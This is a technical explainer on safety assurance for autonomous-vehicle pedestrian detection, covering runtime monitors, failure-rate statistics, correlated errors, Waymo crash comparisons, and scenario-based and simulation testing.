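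More refined methods add up the evidence over time. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies change-point detection to a network that predicts the paths of other road users. The car can soon compare each prediction with what those road users actually did, so the monitor needs no human labels. A standard procedure of this kind keeps a running total

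S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln(g(e_t) / f(e_t)))

where e_t is the latest prediction error, f(e_t) how likely that error is in familiar traffic, and g(e_t) how likely it is in unfamiliar traffic. The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit.

Researchers judge these methods by the delay before a true alarm and the mean time to a false one. In the basic theory, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the mean time between false alarms. If each unfamiliar frame adds 1 to the total on average, a monitor with one false alarm an hour needs about 10.5 frames to detect a change, and one with a false alarm every 100 hours needs about 15. Making false alarms 100 times rarer therefore adds only about half a second of delay, but in 15 frames the example car travels 21 metres, more than the 19 it needs to confirm a pedestrian and stop.

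The theory also requires a good description of normal errors, which vary with the traffic. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) therefore models them as switching between hidden modes. It grades driving data sets from easy to hard by how far apart the modes are and how much the errors vary within each mode.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

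Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would barely reduce the example network's 10% miss rate. Suppose 1 pedestrian appearance in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the network misses all of these. Of the 1,000 misses in every 10,000 appearances, only one would involve an unfamiliar appearance, and the other 999 would involve people who look much like those in the training data.

| | The network is right | The network is wrong |
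|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | It detects an adult on a zebra crossing in daylight | It misses a similar adult on the same crossing |
| Unfamiliar input | It detects a person in a carnival costume | It misses a person carrying a mattress |

An out-of-distribution detector should raise an alarm in both cases in the bottom row, even though the network handles the carnival costume correctly. It raises no alarm in the top row, even when the network misses a person.

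Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well out-of-distribution methods predict when an object detector will miss people. They ran YOLOv8, a common object detector, on everyday photos of the kind it was trained on, and called a photo unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. Three out-of-distribution methods gave an unsafe photo a higher alarm score than a safe one only 52% to 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their own monitor, trained on examples of the detector's failures, did so 93% of the time. When set to reject 5% of the safe photos, it raised the share of people detected in the accepted photos from 64.3% to 84.5%.

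The comparison favours the trained monitor, because the other methods were not trained on labelled failures. A simpler monitor trained on the same labels reached 69.1%. The test photos contain four people on average, and someone is more likely to be missed in a crowded photo, so part of the first monitor's success may come from recognising crowds. The out-of-distribution methods' poor result is still informative, because finding unfamiliar photos is a different task from finding missed people.

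The trained monitor was much less effective on unfamiliar images. In photos of rain, snow and fog, it raised the share of people detected from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over six unfamiliar types of image, including sketches and cartoons, the share rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, but its results contradict this.

When a perception model confidently misses a person in a familiar-looking image, both hardware diagnostics and monitors for unfamiliar inputs can fail to catch the error. The diagnostics find no fault, the image resembles the training data, and the models in an ensemble may all give the same wrong answer. A separate sensor may still detect the person, but only if its own perception works in that scene.

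### Checking the output against rules

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, propose a monitor that checks the network's outputs against a formal rule. Engineers write the rule in a logic for signals that change over time, and a program converts it into a small piece of monitoring software. One of their examples is

G((distance < 30 ∧ pedestrian) → F[0, 0.1](confidence > 0.8))

G means "always" and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point in the next 0.1 seconds". Whenever a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds.

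A test of a related rule in the CARLA simulator used an older version of YOLO. The rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 ordinary runs, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the rule 31 times, and the monitor detected 29 of these failures (93.5%).

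With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% per run. If a run lasted a minute, that would mean about two false alarms an hour.

A larger problem is that they counted failures with the same rule that the monitor checks, so a high detection rate is unsurprising. In one case, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the network's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. This counted as both a failure and a successful detection, although the network never lost the pedestrian. In a more convincing case, glare made the network miss someone for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking had disappeared. It could not have raised this alarm for a pedestrian the network had never detected.

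In both failures that the monitor missed, the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest a new rule that a pedestrian must not receive the label "statue". A simulator can check this because it contains the true identity of every object, but a car on the road would need another source for that information.

They also suggest that a monitor developed to ASIL B could support a network in an ASIL D function. ISO 26262 allows engineers to split an ASIL D requirement between independent elements, but if the monitor meets only ASIL B, the network must also meet ASIL B. If the network meets no ASIL, the monitor must meet ASIL D on its own.

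### After the alarm

Yang and Wang distinguish three reactions. A fail-safe system brings the vehicle to a state of minimal risk, for instance by stopping. A fail-operational system switches to a backup and continues. A fail-degraded system continues with reduced performance, such as a lower speed and a longer following distance.

Stopping a car is less simple than stopping a machine in a factory, even if the car avoids braking hard in traffic. At 110 km/h on a motorway, gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 15 seconds and 233 metres. The car has to stay in its lane throughout, possibly using the same perception system that triggered the alarm, and it may end up stationary in fast traffic. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) proposes a separate supervisor channel that takes over and performs a safety manoeuvre when the main channel cannot handle its own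 error, but the supervisor also needs reliable perception of the road.

Handing over to a human also takes time. If a driver needs five seconds to look up and understand the situation, the example car travels 69 metres in that time. A driver who receives 1,800 false alarms an hour will soon ignore them.

Slowing down is often the best response to an alarm that doesn't identify the problem, because it helps with many kinds of error. At 30 km/h, the example car needs less than 9 metres to confirm a pedestrian and stop, compared with 19 metres at 50 km/h. But slowing from 50 to 30 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 31 metres, so the alarm must come well before the pedestrian appears. Slowing down therefore works much better for fog or an unfamiliar type of road, which the car enters gradually, than for a person who steps out from behind a van.

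Developers can also use the alarms after the drive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists slow shifts in the data as something a detector should find, and these may only show up over many trips. Yang and Wang would send each violation back to the engineers so they can retrain the model. A false alarm then takes up a reviewer's time instead of causing an unnecessary stop. At ten seconds per image, though, checking the 1,800 images from an hour of driving would take five hours.

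## Failure rates and independence

A monitor catches some of a network's errors while the car is driving. To judge whether the rest are acceptable, engineers need to know how often they will occur. Safety engineering has established methods for calculating such rates for hardware, but applying them to a network requires care.

### Why hardware has a failure rate

Chips and connectors break at unpredictable times because of wear, heat or radiation. Suppose 10,000 identical camera chips run for 10,000 hours each and five of them fail. The failure rate λ is then five in 100 million hours. If the rate stays constant, the chance that a chip survives for t hours is

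R(t) = e^(−λt)

A programming fault is present in every copy of the program from the start. The program fails whenever the triggering input occurs, so testing 10,000 copies on the same input reveals no more than testing one. ISO 26262 therefore sets numerical targets only for random hardware failures. For design faults, it prescribes development, review and testing methods, which are stricter at higher ASILs.

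The usual target for ASIL D is that random hardware failures violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. At that rate, a fleet of a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would have fewer than four such failures a year.

This target doesn't cover the example network's misses, because they occur when the hardware is working correctly. A single missed frame is also much less serious than a violated safety goal. If pedestrians are in view 1% of the time, the network misses 36 appearances an hour, but many of these misses do no harm because it detects the person in the next frame. Under Warg and colleagues' proposed risk norm, engineers would need a failure rate for the network too, because the norm's limits apply whatever the cause of the harm.

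### A rate for a stated mix of inputs

A trained network normally gives the same output every time it processes the same image, so its errors aren't random in the way that chip failures are. The randomness comes from the street, where nobody knows which image will come next. The miss rate is therefore

m = Σ P(c) · m_c

where P(c) is the share of pedestrian appearances that occur in condition c, and m_c is the miss rate in that condition. Suppose the example network misses 5% of appearances by day and 25% at dusk. If a quarter of appearances are at dusk, the overall rate is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 25% = 10%. If half are at dusk, the same network misses 15%.

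Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) call it meaningless to test a network without considering where it will operate, in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*. Software reliability engineers call the set of shares P(c) an operational profile, and use it to weight test results by expected use. If testers collect as many pictures at dusk as by day, they will measure a miss rate of 15%, but they can use the profile to calculate the 10% that applies on the street.

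Labelling images is expensive, so developers want a precise estimate from as few as possible. With 900 randomly chosen appearances and a true miss rate of 10%, the standard error is one percentage point. Fixing the sample at 75% daytime and 25% dusk gives the same precision with 825 appearances, because the proportions no longer vary by chance. Li and colleagues instead grouped images by the activations in the network's last hidden layer, and needed only about half as many labels as with random sampling. Grouping by the network's confidence worked well for a network that suited its surroundings but poorly for one that didn't, and developers most need the test in the second case.

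Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed the weighting further in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often the network is wrong within each cell, and weight each estimate by how often inputs from that cell occur in use. Results from local robustness tests can then be combined into an overall failure rate. But the weights are hard to obtain. A carmaker can look up how much driving takes place at dusk, but has no such figure for unusual inputs such as pedestrians carrying mattresses.

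### Multiplying the misses

An AND gate in a fault tree multiplies the probabilities of the events below it, which is correct only if they are independent. The earlier figure of one in 10 billion (0.1¹⁰) for missing a pedestrian in all ten frames depends on the same assumption. Suppose instead that the network misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in every frame because of how that person looks, and misses everyone else in 9.91% of frames. The average miss rate is still 10% per frame, but the chance of missing a pedestrian in all ten frames is now at least 1 in 1,000, which is 10 million times higher. Using a camera that takes 20 pictures a second would not bring that chance below 1 in 1,000, because the network would miss the same people in the extra frames.

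To distinguish the two networks, testers have to track many individual pedestrians through the video. A recording of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody whom the second network always misses, no matter how many frames show each person.

The same problem affects combinations of different parts. In the earlier fault tree, a collision can occur when the network misses a pedestrian and the driver also fails to react. Suppose each of these happens in 1% of encounters. If they are independent, both happen in 1 encounter in 10,000. But suppose the car faces a low sun in 5% of encounters, and that the network and the driver then each fail 10% of the time. To keep the averages at 1%, each must fail in about 0.53% of the other encounters. Even if the two are independent within each condition, both now fail in

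0.05 × 0.1² + 0.95 × 0.0053² ≈ 0.00053

of all encounters, or about 1 in 1,900. The independence assumption would understate the risk by a factor of five.

Hardware engineers also have to deal with common causes of failure, such as two sensors sharing a power supply. They can find the shared supply on a circuit diagram and give each sensor its own. Common causes are harder to find in two neural networks. If both were trained on images labelled under instructions to leave out people who were more than 80% hidden, both may fail to detect a child mostly hidden behind a car bonnet.

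### Shared errors in programs and networks

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a hypothetical missile-defence task, and Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs. The programs failed on an average of about 0.07% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and eight failed together on two inputs.

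Programmers can work separately and still find the same cases difficult. Eckhardt and Lee had shown in 1985 what this implies mathematically. If θ(x) is the chance that a separately developed program fails on input x, the chance that two such programs both fail on a random input is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, so any difference in difficulty makes joint failures more frequent than they would be under independence. The low-sun example follows the same formula, with the network and the driver in place of the two programs.

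Some pedestrians are harder to detect than others, so the formula gives a good reason to expect networks to make errors on the same people. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured this for image classifiers with

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of images on which two networks are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means that they always succeed and fail together. They found that networks with quite different architectures made errors on many of the same images. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss 10% of people. Independence implies that they agree on 82% of people and both miss 1%. If they actually agree on 96%, κ is 0.78 and both miss 8%.

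*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared over 350 language models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. More accurate networks may therefore be less independent in driving too, but this has not yet been shown, and detecting pedestrians is very different from answering questions.

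A camera and a radar are less alike than two networks that process the same picture, so combining them should help more. Developers can measure how much by counting the people whom both sensors miss, but they need labels from another source. If annotators rely on the same camera and lidar data, they will not label a person who is invisible in both, and the count will leave out any joint miss of that person.

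Redundancy can still be worthwhile when errors are correlated. In the low-sun example, the two together fail about 19 times less often than either does alone. Multiplying their failure rates would wrongly give a factor of 100.

### How many miles without a death

Engineers can measure how often the complete vehicle crashes instead of combining the failure rates of its parts. The crash rate includes the effects of every common cause of failure that occurred during the drive. But the most serious crashes are rare, so their rate is hard to measure.

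Suppose a car kills people at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after n miles without a death, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied it to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using an American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

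n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h) would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles the test requires. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

Minor crashes provide evidence much sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the least severe crashes. But a low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of deaths. A car could be very good at avoiding scrapes when parking and still fail to detect a particular kind of pedestrian when driving at full speed.

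### Adding what engineers already believe

The rule of three leaves out everything engineers knew before the test drive. Conservative Bayesian inference uses some of that knowledge without requiring a complete description of their beliefs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

In a simple version, an assessor wants to show that the death rate is no higher than p. From the design and earlier tests, the assessor is already confident, with probability θ, that the rate is no higher than a stricter limit ε. Many distributions of belief fit this statement, and the method chooses the one least favourable to the car. It assumes that the rate is exactly ε with probability θ and barely above p with probability 1 − θ. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car meets p is at least

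θ·e^(−εn) / (θ·e^(−εn) + (1 − θ)·e^(−pn))

If p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of that, an assessor whose prior confidence θ is 90% needs 76 million miles to reach 95% confidence. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 300 million miles, more than the rule of three requires.

If ε equals p, the confidence never rises above θ, because in the worst case the car's failure rate is so close to p that no amount of driving can show which side of the limit it is on. Engineers therefore gain more from the method if they can argue beforehand that the car is much safer than required, but the method includes no way to justify that belief for a neural network. Assessors should fix θ before they see the results, since a generous value can replace more than 200 million miles of driving.

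### The newest fleet comparison

The newest comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company. It covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five American urban areas up to June 2026. The table gives the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures. Waymo plots its own 95% confidence intervals, but those in the table are approximations calculated from the counts, treating the human benchmark as exact.

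| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The Waymo crash data come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense parts of a city.

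Drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the benchmark for reported injuries by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern assistance systems. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference. Waymo can't separate sober drivers from drunk ones because nobody records how many miles each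 group drives. Waymo's benchmark also has no adjustment for the time of day.

The improvement varies a lot by crash type. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones, which make up almost half of its remaining injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types. It can therefore include operators that publish no mileage, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often than a human driver.

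All these figures describe a complete vehicle with several kinds of sensor and conventional software, supported by remote staff who can advise it. They don't give the miss rate of the vehicle's pedestrian detector, and they can't be transferred to the example car, which has one camera and a human driver.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar result with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 records that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, involved manual driving or weren't crashes, which left 736 with a usable description.

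Three researchers read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Two of them had to agree on each case, or all three discussed it. They judged that 22% of the crashes met this standard or might have. This method avoids estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report, but the judgement is subjective.

Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Collision Repair Mag reports 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Based on the 64 crashes, the interval for that reduction is roughly 60% to 76%. The two rates would be equal if the researchers had missed about 139 reportable Waymo crashes.

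IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, very close to Waymo's figure. It found that Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often in Phoenix but only 35% less often in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different outcomes and years. IIHS also compares Waymo with the average for the whole urban area, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards busy districts, which raises it. The weighting is reasonable, but it makes the reported benefit larger.

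The study isn't fully independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo. Companies must report crashes but not miles, so IIHS could not calculate a rate for Cruise, which had 50 police-reportable crashes in the same data. Teoh and colleagues consider their method unsustainable as fleets grow, because someone has to read every report. IIHS concludes that current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) also reports that there is no common way to measure companies' safety claims because the data are inconsistent.

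### Deaths, new cities and new software

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths statistically, and counts them together with serious injuries. Even if none of its three most serious crashes had been fatal, the rule of three would only show that its death rate is below 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the national average of 1.09 in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. That average also includes freeways and rural roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city driving.

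The large reduction in serious injuries probably means fewer deaths too, as long as the same kinds of crash cause both. It is weaker evidence about the risk of a rare fault that would kill several people at once. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also note that the cars are restricted to pre-mapped urban roads.

In a new city, a comparison with human drivers becomes informative sooner for common outcomes than for rare ones. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in its first 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.9, but a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 15% chance of the same record. For injuries of any severity, Waymo had about 7 crashes where 56 were expected, which is hard to attribute to luck. IIHS found that Waymo crashed 4% more often in Austin, but this means very little because the data covered only about 555,000 miles,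 in which one would expect about two crashes at the average human rate.

Miles driven in other cities help estimate the failure rate in a new city only if the system receives similar inputs there. Waymo's current areas get hardly any snow, so its record provides almost no evidence about driving in snow, however many miles it adds in Phoenix.

A software update raises the same problem in cities where the fleet already drives, because the old version drove all the past miles. A retrained network can miss people whom the old one detected. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, because splitting them would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions. This is a sensible way to measure the service's record so far, but it could hide a bad release. If a new version drove the last 10% of the miles and caused injuries at twice the old rate, the combined rate would rise by only 10%.

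CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives the total up to March 2026 as more than 220 million miles, so the fleet drove about 50 million of them in the last three months of that period. Human drivers would have had about ten crashes with serious injuries over that distance, so if every car had run the same release, three months would have been enough to reveal a large difference in the rate of such crashes. But if no one had died, the data would show only that the release's death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the average in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

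These results also arrive after the release has carried passengers for three months. Until then, engineers can use the earlier record only as part of their prior confidence θ, together with evidence that the update changed little or made the car safer. That case is much easier to make for a one-line change to the brake rule than for a retrained pedestrian detector.

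## Tests of the whole driving function

Engineers test the complete driving function in simulation and on closed tracks before a release carries passengers. They can't rely on component scores alone, because the same error can be harmless in one car and fatal in another. If the example network detects a pedestrian half a second late, the car travels 7 metres further at 50 km/h but less than 3 at 20 km/h. Components can also hide or amplify each other's errors. For example, the brake rule's five-frame memory also makes every false alarm last longer.

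### From a sentence to a test run

Carmakers have traditionally shown that driver assistance systems are safe by driving many test kilometres. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, consider this uneconomical for higher levels of automation and propose varying the driving situations deliberately instead. They describe each scenario at three levels of detail, shown here for a pedestrian who crosses the road:

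| Level | Example | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Functional scenario | A car drives past parked cars, and a pedestrian steps out between two of them | Experts discuss hazards |
| Logical scenario | Car speed 30 to 50 km/h, walking speed 0.5 to 2.5 m/s, pedestrian comes into view 10 to 40 metres ahead | Engineers write technical requirements |
| Concrete scenario | 50 km/h, 1.5 m/s, 25 metres | Testers run it in a simulator or on a track |

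A scenario becomes a test case when testers add a criterion for passing (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020, *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*). Here the criterion could be that the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian. The example car needs 19 metres to confirm a pedestrian and stop, so it stops 6 metres short of her if the network detects her in every frame. If the network misses her in the first five frames, the car hits her at about 14 km/h.

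*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) reports that a carmaker used a UN regulation to derive logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system. It also distinguishes two meanings of "concrete scenario", which can be a list of values like the one in the table or a full specification of how everyone involved moves. The difference matters when testers compare results, because two simulators can start from the same list and still move the pedestrian differently.

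Logical scenarios can come from experts or from recorded traffic. Neurohr and colleagues note that experts can't think of every combination, while a recording helps only if the relevant event left a trace in it.

As in pairwise testing, testers have to assume that one run is representative of similar ones. That assumption is reasonable for braking distance, which changes smoothly with speed, but Neurohr and colleagues consider it doubtful for learned perception. The car may pass with the pedestrian at 25 metres and at 26, yet fail at 25.5 because her coat lines up with a pattern on the wall behind her. Choosing test values by how often they occur in traffic makes the tests more realistic but can leave out a rare combination that is especially dangerous.

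### Danger measures

Most test runs end without a collision, so testers also measure how close the car came to one. The commonest measure is time to collision, which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to a 1972 proposal by Hayward. For a pedestrian straight ahead it is

TTC = d / v

where d is the distance and v the speed at which the car approaches. At 50 km/h and 25 metres, the time to collision is 1.8 seconds, and the example car can still stop. At 100 km/h and 50 metres it is also 1.8 seconds, but the same car would hit the pedestrian at about 50 km/h. A single threshold therefore doesn't suit all speeds.

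Time to collision is also undefined for some near misses. If the pedestrian leaves the car's path half a second before the car arrives, the two are never on a collision course. Post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it, is 0.5 seconds in this case. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) lists dozens of such measures. Neurohr and colleagues expect testers to need several at once, and note that someone has to set a threshold for each.

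### Track tests

On a closed track, testers can run a concrete scenario with the real car and a dummy pedestrian on a moving platform. The test includes things a simulator may leave out, such as the camera's exposure time, a delay in the brake hydraulics or worn tyres. Testers can also repeat the run, which matters because a network may detect the same dummy in one run and miss it in the next.

Each test run with a dummy pedestrian takes several minutes, and by the rule of three, even 100 runs without a collision leave a collision rate of up to 3% plausible. The results will also be too favourable if the network detects the dummy's stiff outline more easily than a person carrying a mattress.

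### Letting a program find the failures

Adaptive stress testing leaves the choice of disturbances to a reinforcement learning program. Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for an aircraft collision avoidance system, and Mark Koren and colleagues applied it in 2018 to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At each time step, the program might change the pedestrian's pace or add an error to a distance measurement. It earns a reward for causing a collision and loses points for unlikely disturbances. Among all sequences of disturbances a_1 to a_T that end in a collision, it looks for the one that maximises

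Σ ln p(a_t)

where p(a_t) is the probability of the disturbance at step t.

Suppose one route to a collision requires the network to miss a pedestrian in ten frames in a row, and each miss has a probability of 10%. Another requires the pedestrian to stop suddenly, which has a probability of 1%, and the network to miss her in three frames. If all these events are independent, the second route is 100,000 times as likely, so the program should report it first. But if misses cluster on particular people, as they may in the example network, the first route is far more likely than the program calculates. The method is good at producing scenarios that engineers can examine to find and repair faults. It doesn't produce a failure rate, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the car is safe.

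### Importance sampling

Accelerated evaluation does estimate a rate. Testers make dangerous situations more common than they are in traffic, then correct for this in the calculation:

P(collision) ≈ (1/n) · Σ I(x_i) · p(x_i) / q(x_i)

Here x_i is the i-th of n test scenarios, and I(x_i) is 1 if the scenario ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The scenario's probability is p(x_i) in real traffic and q(x_i) in the test.

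Suppose a pedestrian steps out late in 1 of 10,000 approaches to a crossing, and testers make this happen in half of 1,000 simulated approaches. If 50 of these end in a collision, testers weight each collision by 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated collision rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 100,000 approaches. At the real rate of late pedestrians, testers would need about 5 million approaches to see 50 collisions.

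Feng and colleagues took this much further in a 2023 *Nature* study, using reinforcement learning to train simulated vehicles that drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous manoeuvre at a critical moment. To make the learning manageable, they removed the uneventful moments from the training data. They reported that their method evaluated an automated vehicle 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. They also ran a real car on test tracks among virtual vehicles, so these tests couldn't show how well a camera would detect real ones.

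The speed-up depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. If one of the 500 ordinary approaches in the pedestrian example ended in a collision, its weight would be about 2, and the estimate would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 500. More often, the ordinary half would contain no such collision, and testers would underestimate the risk without noticing. Networks that miss people in plain daylight are therefore hard to test with this method, because testers can easily add more late steps into the road, but nobody knows which ordinary-looking pedestrians to add.

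### Simulated sensors and the gap to reality

A test that includes perception needs artificial sensor data. Simulators such as CARLA render this data with a graphics engine, while newer ones learn to generate it from recordings. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) describes one of the newer simulators, HUGSIM, which reconstructs recorded streets so that the car can leave its original path and still receive a matching camera view. World models are networks that predict how the scene will develop after each action, and some also generate the camera images. They save people from building the scene by hand, but they can omit a pedestrian from later predictions after the pedestrian walks behind a van, which would make a planner that ignores hidden people look safe.

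Engineers can check a simulator by running the same network on real images and on simulated copies, by comparing simulated road users with recorded ones, and by repeating track tests in the simulator to see whether the car brakes at the same distance. Matching averages are not enough for any of these checks. Suppose the example network misses 100 of 1,000 real pedestrians and 100 of their simulated copies, but misses only 20 pedestrians in both sets. The miss rates match, but the simulator would not reproduce 80 of the 100 real misses.

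*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports substantial gaps between simulation and reality in sensor noise, lighting and the behaviour of other road users. Behaviour may be the hardest of these to simulate. *DriveE2E* (2025) warns that simulated drivers who react to the car can be unstable or unrealistic. It therefore makes them follow real recorded paths, so they don't react to the car at all.

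Simulation scores can depend heavily on how the simulator controls the other vehicles. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Recorded human drives scored 94 out of 100 when the other vehicles followed their recordings, but only 80 when a simple driving formula controlled them. The human's path was the same in both cases, so it no longer fitted the traffic when the other vehicles moved differently.

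None of these comparisons measures how well a simulated result predicts a real drive. That is hard to measure with recordings, because recorded traffic can't respond to a car. *WorkIng* (2026) contains both real and simulated motorway roadworks, but two planners could drive only in its simulated half.

### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop test gives the planner a recorded scene and compares its planned path with the one the human driver took. The next scene also comes from the recording, whatever path the planner chose. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, so what it encounters next depends on its actions.

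| Test | Other road users | The car's sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | Follow the recording | Recorded |
| Closed loop with recorded traffic | Follow the recording | Simulated along the car's new path |
| Closed loop with reactive traffic | Respond to the car | Simulated along the car's new path |

Some closed-loop tests, including nuPlan, skip the sensor data and give the planner the true position of every object.

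Suppose one planner steers the example car 1 degree too far left in every frame, and another alternates between 1 degree too far left and 1 degree too far right. Both have the same average error in an open-loop test. On the road, the first drifts 1.2 metres to the left in five seconds, while the second wobbles by a few centimetres. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found that models with identical prediction errors could drive very differently in CARLA. They predicted driving quality better by adding up errors over time and weighting them by speed, and by using images from side-facing cameras.

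*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives further reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results can disagree. Open-loop tests lack feedback from other road users, while closed-loop results depend on details of the simulator and of the controller that turns a path into steering. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators, not final evidence of driving quality.

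### Planners that change places

Dauner and colleagues compared planners in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned, receives no data on other road users | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
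| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules and short simulations | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Car-following formula | 38 | 76 | 77 |

The ranking of planners almost reverses between open-loop and closed-loop tests. The planner with the best open-loop score receives only the car's recent motion and the centre line of its route, so it can't detect people in the road. It scores well because those two inputs are usually enough to predict where a human driver went.

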